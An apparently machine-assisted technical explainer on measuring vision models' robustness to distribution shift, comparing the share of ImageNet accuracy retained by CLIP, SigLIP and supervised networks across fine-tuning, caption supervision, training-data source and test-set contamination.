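The 0.3-point difference between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L is smaller than every figure in the table. ConvNeXt-B's 2.3-point lead over Swin-B exceeds sampling error, but with one run of each network, it is convincing only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.8 points. The lead is also smaller than the difference between two teams' results for ConvNeXt-B, which were 69.9 and 72.6 percent retained. The gaps of 8.3 and 14.4 points between ConvNeXt-Base and ViT-Base are too large for any row of the table to explain, though a difference in training recipes could explain them.

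## Comparing training regimes

A difference in training confounds a comparison of architectures, but sometimes researchers want to measure the effect of that difference. Most comparisons of training regimes compare CLIP with networks trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP was trained on different images, with captions instead of labels, and can classify without fine-tuning on ImageNet. Each of these differences affects the percentage of performance retained.

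### CLIP and a ResNet with the same base accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the ResNet gets worse as the test images become less like ImageNet, while CLIP stays fairly accurate. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP models reduce the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural distribution shifts by up to 75 percent.

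When networks have the same base accuracy, ranking them by the share retained gives the same order as ranking them by shifted accuracy. However, the 75 percent reduction in the gap between base and shifted accuracy can be converted into a share retained. If one network retains $R$ percent, and another with the same base accuracy has a gap smaller by a fraction $g$, the second retains $R+g(100-R)$ percent. With a 75 percent reduction, if the ResNet retains 40 percent, the CLIP model would retain 85 percent.

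In the same paper, Radford and colleagues report that a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on these shifted images as on the validation set. This figure can't cover all 1,000 classes, because a network with 76 percent accuracy makes 24 mistakes per 100 images, and five times 24 is more than 100. They presumably counted mistakes only on the easier classes that each shifted set shares with ImageNet.

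The 2022 meta-analysis by Feuer and colleagues allows a similar comparison under one protocol. CLIP ViT-L/14 has a base accuracy of 76.2 percent and averages 72.4 percent on the five natural shifts, so it retains 95 percent of its performance. The supervised ResNet-34 starts at 73.3 percent but averages 31.0 percent on the shifts, retaining 42 percent. The trend line would explain about two points of that 53-point gap. CLIP's network is also much larger, but size alone doesn't produce this result, since a ViT-L/16 trained on 300 million images without captions has 85.2 percent base accuracy and averages 56.4 percent on the shifts, 16 points less than CLIP.

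### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

CLIP's share falls after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but this alone doesn't show that its accuracy on shifted images fell. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the accuracies needed to check. The table covers ViT-B/16 networks and averages accuracy over the usual five natural shifts. LAION-2B is a public collection of two billion captioned images from the web.

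| Pretraining data | Final step | Base accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | None (zero-shot) | 64.4 | 54.1 | 84.0 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 85.3 | 58.1 | 68.1 |
| LAION-2B | None (zero-shot) | 70.2 | 57.6 | 82.0 |
| LAION-2B | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 85.5 | 58.5 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 84.5 | 53.1 | 62.9 |
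| ImageNet, with labels | – | 79.2 | 36.1 | 45.6 |

Both image-text networks retain a much smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, even though both are slightly more accurate on the shifted images. The share fell because ImageNet accuracy, the denominator, rose by 21 points for OpenAI's network and by 15 for the one trained on LAION-2B. If OpenAI's network had gained the same four points on the shifted images and none on ImageNet, its share would have risen to 90.2 percent.

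The gain under shift comes mostly from ImageNetV2, the set closest to ImageNet. OpenAI's network improves by 17.9 points there but loses 7.6 points on ImageNet-R. On the four sets other than ImageNetV2, its average hardly changes (53.2 and 53.7 percent), and the average of the LAION-2B network falls from 56.4 to 54.2. The zero-shot figures may also be a little low, which would exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues measure 59.6 percent base accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, while Feuer and colleagues measured 63.3. Different prompts could explain the difference.

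The table also shows that CLIP's lead over supervised networks shrinks when CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet. The zero-shot LAION-2B network retains 19 points more than the network pretrained on ImageNet-21K. When both are fine-tuned on ImageNet, the lead is 5.5 points, and the difference in base accuracy would explain about one of those points. Comparing a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one therefore mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of fine-tuning.

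Larger CLIP models can also lose accuracy under shift. In their 2023 paper on data budgets, Feuer and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders of CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for four epochs, using captions made from the correct labels. Base accuracy rose from 76 to 83 percent, while average accuracy on four natural shifts fell from 72 to 69 percent, so the share retained fell from 94.7 to 83.1 percent. About two thirds of that drop comes from the higher base accuracy and the rest from the lower shifted accuracy.

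Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on the images a user expects. If a fraction $w$ of them resemble ImageNet and the rest resemble the shifted sets, fine-tuning gains $7w$ points and loses $3(1-w)$. It therefore raises overall accuracy if more than 30 percent of the images resemble ImageNet.

A method called WiSE-FT tries to avoid the trade by mixing the weights of the two models. With $\theta_0$ for the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

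$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Feuer and colleagues note that for some shifts there is a value of $\alpha$ at which both accuracies rise, although the resulting model is still less robust than an image-text model that reaches the same base accuracy without fine-tuning. The evaluator has to choose $\alpha$, and each choice gives a different share.

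### Fine-tuning on small datasets

People also fine-tune pretrained models on datasets much smaller than ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark for this case, ImageNet-RIB (for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark). It uses eight test sets: the five natural shifts, ImageNet-C, and two sets of validation images that a program has turned into cartoons or drawings. The procedure is to fine-tune a model on one of the eight, test it on the other seven, and repeat until each set has served for training. The score, mean robustness improvement, is the average change in accuracy on the sets that weren't used for training. For $n$ sets,

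$$\mathrm{mRI}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}\right),$$

where $A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the model's accuracy on set $j$ before this training and $A_i^{(j)}$ its accuracy after training on set $i$.

All the ViT-B/16 networks in the next table had already learned ImageNet's classes. Each then trained for ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent. The two supervised networks used AugReg, a recipe of image augmentation and regularisation.

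| Pretraining data | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 |

The networks that were most accurate under shift at the start became the least accurate. Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP models that had never been fine-tuned on ImageNet. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on a 100-million-image subset of LAION lost 7.3 points, while one pretrained on 400 million images lost 23.8 and one pretrained on two billion lost 33.0.

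They tested several explanations. Overfitting seems unlikely to be the main one, since the image-text networks learned the new dataset more slowly than the ImageNet-21K network and lost accuracy on the other sets early in training. The drawings and sketches aren't the cause either, because fine-tuning on the photographs in the ImageNet validation set also caused a collapse. The size of the new dataset matters. When they fine-tuned a CLIP model on smaller and smaller parts of the ImageNet training set, its accuracy fell on both ordinary and shifted images.

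The size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings. With AdamW, another method of adjusting weights, and a much lower learning rate, the LAION-2B network lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. That left it at 56.7 percent, well above the ImageNet network's starting 42.7 percent. Training only the last layer lowered its score by 2.0 points. The experiments are good evidence that careless fine-tuning can ruin a large image-text model, but weaker evidence that someone with a small dataset should start from a smaller model.

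The retained share can miss such a collapse completely. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 CLIP models on StanfordCars, a dataset with 196 types of car, and then tested them on ImageNet and its shifted sets. These are the averages over the five natural shifts:

| Pretraining data | Stage | Base accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 100 million images | Before | 52.5 | 38.7 | 73.7 |
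| LAION, 100 million images | After | 43.9 | 30.3 | 69.1 |
| LAION-2B | Before | 66.6 | 51.8 | 77.8 |
| LAION-2B | After | 6.8 | 5.6 | 82.4 |

The share rose for the LAION-2B model, which lost nine tenths of its accuracy on every kind of image, and fell for the other model, which still works fairly well. To judge what fine-tuning did to a model, a researcher has to compare its accuracy on shifted images before and after fine-tuning, as ImageNet-RIB does, or divide both of those accuracies by the base accuracy from before fine-tuning.

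### The models that retained 90 percent

In their 2022 meta-analysis, Feuer and colleagues also asked what CLIP ViT-L/14, ALIGN and BASIC, the only models to pass their 90 percent threshold, have in common. The paper lists four properties that all three have and that no other tested model combines:

1. They learned to match images with texts.
2. They learned from about 400 million or more images with noisy labels.
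3. They use a large image network.
4. They trained long enough to reach at least 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

The paper's definition of a robust classifier already includes the fourth property. All three models have the other three properties, so we can't tell from their success which of those properties matter. We can't tell from the models trained without captions either. FixResNeXt101-V2 and SEER both learned from about a billion images and retained 79.5 and 67.8 percent, respectively, but FixResNeXt learned from labels and SEER from a self-supervised task. Nearly all the accurate models without captions were also fitted to ImageNet's labels, while the three that passed were tested zero-shot. The ViT-B/16 results above suggest how much difference that makes.

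On natural shifts, image-text models retained a larger share of their performance than the other models at every level of base accuracy. Among models with base accuracy below 50 percent, image-text models retained 52 to 72 percent and the others 27 to 39 percent. Among models with base accuracy between 50 and 75 percent, the ranges were 71 to 77 percent and 32 to 42 percent. On synthetic shifts, the two groups' ranges overlapped below 75 percent base accuracy, so the advantage was specific to natural shifts.

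The ratio can make a small model look better than it is. The paper describes it as striking that OpenCLIP's ResNet-50, after 30 epochs on eight graphics processors, comes within ten percent of the proportional robustness of SEER, which has about ten billion parameters and trained on almost 500 processors. In the paper's table, OpenCLIP's share is even higher than SEER's, 71.5 percent against 67.8. But SEER's base accuracy is 85.8 percent and OpenCLIP's is 36.0, so SEER classified about 58 percent of the shifted images correctly and OpenCLIP about 26 percent.

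### Captions, labels and the source of the images

The same team then trained its own models to separate the effect of captions from that of the images. For *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer and colleagues assembled CaptionNet, a set of training datasets for 100 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-100 has photographs with checked labels and Flickr captions. LAION-100 has captioned images from the web, and YFCC-100 has captioned images from Flickr.

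A ResNet-50 can be trained on each collection with either CLIP's method, which uses captions, or ordinary supervised training, which uses labels. Feuer and colleagues labeled the web images by searching each caption for a class name, so an image whose caption mentions an elephant gets the label "elephant". They tested all the models on the same 100 classes and averaged accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

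| Training images | Supervision | Base accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (124,000) | Labels | 80.1 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| ImageNet-100 (124,000) | Captions | 57.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| LAION-100 (454,000) | Captions | 40.2 | 24.4 | 60.7 |
| ImageNet-100 and YFCC-100 (499,000) | Labels | 77.3 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| ImageNet-100 and YFCC-100 (499,000) | Captions | 63.7 | 25.4 | 39.9 |
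| ImageNet-100 and LAION-100 (578,000) | Labels | 81.1 | 43.8 | 54.0 |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION-100 (578,000) | Captions | 58.3 | 31.7 | 54.4 |

The model trained on LAION-100's captions retains 60.7 percent of its ordinary accuracy when tested on shifted images, 19 points more than the model trained on ImageNet-100's labels. Ranking the two by this percentage would favor the caption-trained model, even though the label-trained model classifies more of the shifted images correctly (33.3 percent against 24.4) and twice as many of the ordinary ones.

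The last two rows are a fairer test of captions because both models were trained on the same images. With so few images, the model trained with labels is more accurate than the one trained with captions, by 12 points on the shifted images and 23 points on the ordinary ones. The shares retained are almost equal, so comparing them alone would miss this difference.

The source of the images has a clearer effect. Adding LAION-100 to ImageNet-100 when training a supervised model changed base accuracy by only one point but raised accuracy under shift by 10.5 points. The larger number of images could explain part of this gain, but adding YFCC-100 instead, which gives a dataset of similar size, raised shifted accuracy by only 2.8 points.

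CaptionNet's results for larger collections include two models with similar dataset sizes, the same kind of supervision and similar base accuracy. Feuer and colleagues trained both with CLIP's method, one on 14.8 million images from YFCC and the other on 13.7 million from LAION. The YFCC model has a base accuracy of 75.1 percent and an average shifted accuracy of 42.7 percent, so it retains 56.9 percent. The LAION model has a base accuracy of 74.1 percent and an average shifted accuracy of 52.3 percent, so it retains 70.6 percent. Neither base accuracy nor the use of captions can explain the gap. A result from Crabbé and colleagues also suggests that captions alone don't produce robustness, since CLIP models trained on captioned photographs from ImageNet had no effective robustness.

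Captions still help a model learn from images that supervised training on labels can't use. Supervised training on LAION-100 or YFCC-100 alone failed completely, while CLIP's method worked on both. When Feuer and colleagues added about two million YFCC images chosen for all 1,000 ImageNet classes to ImageNet-100, the captioned model's accuracy under shift rose from 21.7 to 27.2 percent, while the supervised model's fell from 33.3 to 18.1 percent. They also removed every word from the captions that didn't occur in the prompt or the class names. Base accuracy then fell from 57.4 to 47.6 percent and shifted accuracy from 21.7 to 17.7 percent, so the model had been learning from words that the test never used. The share of accuracy retained barely changed, from 37.8 to 37.2 percent.

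In the 2023 experiments with JANuS, the successor to CaptionNet, a supervised ResNet-50 trained on about 2.4 million images reached 92.7 percent base accuracy and 70.2 percent under shift, retaining 75.7 percent. On the same 100 classes, the CaptionNet paper reports 90.0 and 70.7 percent for CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs and retained 78.6 percent. The supervised model had the advantage of training on exactly the classes in the test, and CLIP can recognise many other things. Still, the result shows that a model doesn't need captions or hundreds of millions of images to match a CLIP model on a narrow task. It doesn't refute the meta-analysis, since both models retained well below 90 percent of their base accuracy.

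The number of classes can reverse a comparison between the two kinds of supervision. Feuer and colleagues tested CLIP's ResNet-50 and SWSL, a ResNet-50 that learned from a billion images with weak labels, first on all 1,000 classes and then on ten lists of 100:

| Model | Number of classes | Base accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 59.9 | 43.1 | 71.9 |
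| SWSL ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 83.6 | 68.6 | 82.0 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 100 | 85.2 | 71.8 | 84.3 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 100 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 79.9 |

SWSL is more accurate than CLIP in every comparison. In the share of performance retained, SWSL leads by ten points with 1,000 classes and trails by four with 100. CLIP gains much more from the shorter class lists, probably because text descriptions separate a few varied classes more easily than many similar ones. In an extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained on YFCC captions classifies 74.1 percent of images correctly on 100 varied classes and 8.6 percent on 100 dog breeds.

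### Which images are ordinary for a web-trained model

All these percentages use accuracy on ImageNet photographs as the denominator. The photographs are new to a network trained on ImageNet but resemble its training data. They come from a different dataset than the one used to train a web-trained model, to which sketches and cartoons may be about as familiar. That model's ImageNet accuracy therefore partly reflects distribution shift, so the denominator is lower than it would be on images like its training data.

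Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of in-distribution test set can reverse which models look more robust. They trained standard classifiers on ImageNet, and CLIP models on YFCC. They also built a YFCC test set by matching captions to ImageNet's class names and holding out a balanced sample. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. The ImageNet models lay mostly above when the YFCC test set replaced ImageNet as the reference. In each plot, the models that looked more robust were those that had not trained on the reference data.

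Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies. With $x_1$ for accuracy on the first ordinary test set and $x_2$ for accuracy on the second, the prediction is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,T(x_1,x_2)=w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(x_1)+w_2\,\mathrm{logit}(x_2)+b.$$

The trend line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is still the actual accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy predicted from the fit. To fit the plane to many combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, Shi and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They limited every test set to the shared classes and left out ImageNet-A because of the filter that selected its images.

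As an invented example of what this implies for the retained share, let $w_1=0.4$, $w_2=0.6$ and $b=-0.5$. Both models in the table lie exactly on the plane, so neither has any effective robustness.

| | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on web images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 70 | 55 |
| Accuracy on ordinary web images (%) | 45 | 65 |
| Predicted and actual shifted accuracy (%) | 43.0 | 48.8 |
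| Share of ImageNet accuracy retained (%) | 61.4 | 88.7 |
| Share of web accuracy retained (%) | 95.6 | 75.1 |

The web model retains 27 points more than the ImageNet model when the denominator is performance on ImageNet, and 20 points less when it is performance on the web images. Each model does best when the denominator comes from the other model's training data.

In the real experiments, the apparent advantage of CLIP models mostly disappears. These are average effective robustness values over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet:

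| Comparison | Models | Predicted from ImageNet alone (points) | Predicted from both ordinary sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet models | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC models | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet models | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION models | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The second ordinary test set matters most when the shifted images are artwork. In the comparison with LAION, accuracy on ImageNet alone explains only 22 percent of the variation between models on ImageNet-R and 28 percent on ImageNet-Sketch. Adding accuracy on LAION raises these figures to 98 and 94 percent. On ImageNetV2, accuracy on ImageNet alone already explains 99 percent. One would expect this pattern if LAION contains many drawings and ImageNet very few.

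Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. But a LAION model can still be much more accurate on sketches than an ImageNet model with the same base accuracy, which makes it the better choice for classifying sketches. The plane shows only that the model's accuracy on LAION's own images predicts this advantage. If some of those images are sketches, that accuracy already partly measures the performance on sketches it is meant to predict. The method assumes that the two ordinary test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted ones, which is debatable for LAION and ImageNet-Sketch.

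The plane also fit less well for models that Shi and colleagues hadn't used to make it. Adding the second test set reduced the average effective robustness of downloaded OpenCLIP models trained on LAION from 22.6 to 1.3 points, but on ImageNet-R it was still 7.5 points. Models fine-tuned with WiSE-FT after pretraining on LAION kept 4.7 of their 8.3 points. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about these models because the training distribution of a mixture of two sets of weights is unclear.

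Crabbé and colleagues knew of this work but kept ImageNet as the only ordinary set. They wanted to explain why zero-shot CLIP models do so much better than supervised ones on shifts away from ImageNet, and ImageNet is the natural starting point for that question. The share of ImageNet accuracy retained can be used to answer the same question, but not to tell whether a model has learned to generalise better or has merely seen more kinds of image.

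Outside researchers can't apply the plane to OpenAI's CLIP because doing so requires a test set drawn from its training data, which OpenAI hasn't released.

### Copies of test images

Web data may also contain the test images themselves. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A all consist of pictures that were already online. Suppose a fraction $d$ of a shifted test set was in the training data and the model gets all of those images right, while its accuracy on the rest is $a$. The measured accuracy is

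$$\mathrm{acc}_S=(1-d)\,a+d.$$

If $a$ is 60 percent and 5 percent of the images are copies, the measured accuracy is 62 percent. At a base accuracy of 76 percent, this raises the share retained from 78.9 to 81.6 percent, so a few copies can't account for CLIP's 50-point lead over ResNet-34. Radford and colleagues looked for overlap and judged it low, but *Multimodal Deep Learning* points out that outsiders can't check this.

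ObjectNet offers some independent evidence because its photographs were taken for the dataset, which makes copies much less likely to have reached a web collection before its release in 2019. On ObjectNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 retains 88.8 percent of its base accuracy and ResNet-34 retains 44.5 percent.

Training on copies of the ordinary test images has the opposite effect, because it inflates the denominator. In an extreme case, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on the ImageNet validation set itself. A ViT-B/16 previously trained only on ImageNet then classified 97.5 percent of that set correctly, up from 79.2 percent. Its accuracy also rose on each of the five natural shifts, with the average going from 36.1 to 39.6 percent, but the share retained fell from 45.6 to 40.6 percent. The second share has no useful meaning, because accuracy on images the network was trained on doesn't measure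 how well it recognises new ones.

### SigLIP and SigLIP 2

Most of the models above date from 2023 or earlier. Hwang and colleagues also tested two later image-text models, SigLIP from 2023 and SigLIP 2 from 2025, both trained on a web collection called WebLI. The table compares their zero-shot results with those of two older CLIP models. All four use a ViT-B/16.

| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) | Retained share (%) |
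|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 64.4 | 54.1 | 84.0 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 70.2 | 57.6 | 82.0 |
| SigLIP | 76.1 | 64.6 | 84.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.7 | 63.4 | 91.0 |

SigLIP's percentage of performance retained is less than one point higher than that of OpenAI's CLIP, although its accuracy on the shifted images is over ten points higher. Its accuracy on ordinary images is also higher, by nearly the same proportion, so the ratio barely reflects the improvement.

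SigLIP 2 retains the highest share of its accuracy under shift, but it is less accurate than SigLIP on both ordinary and shifted images. Among the shifted sets, it leads by 9.1 points on ImageNet-A and 3.0 on ObjectNet but trails on the other three. Its effective robustness, measured against the trend line from Crabbé and colleagues, is about 34 points, compared with about 29 for SigLIP, so the less accurate model scores higher on that measure too. Each model would fail one requirement of the 2022 definition of a robust classifier. SigLIP's share is too low, and SigLIP 2's base accuracy is below the required 75 percent.

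SigLIP 2 scores 6.4 points below its predecessor, SigLIP, on ImageNet, which is surprising for a newer model. The cause may be the prompts or the image preparation rather than the model. If a better prompt raised SigLIP 2 to SigLIP's ImageNet accuracy but didn't change its accuracy on the shifted sets, the share of accuracy it retains would drop to 83.3 percent, below SigLIP's. If the prompt also improved accuracy on the shifted sets, the share would be higher than 83.3 percent. Until someone tests each model with the settings that suit it, the six-point difference between their shares is weak evidence that they differ in robustness.
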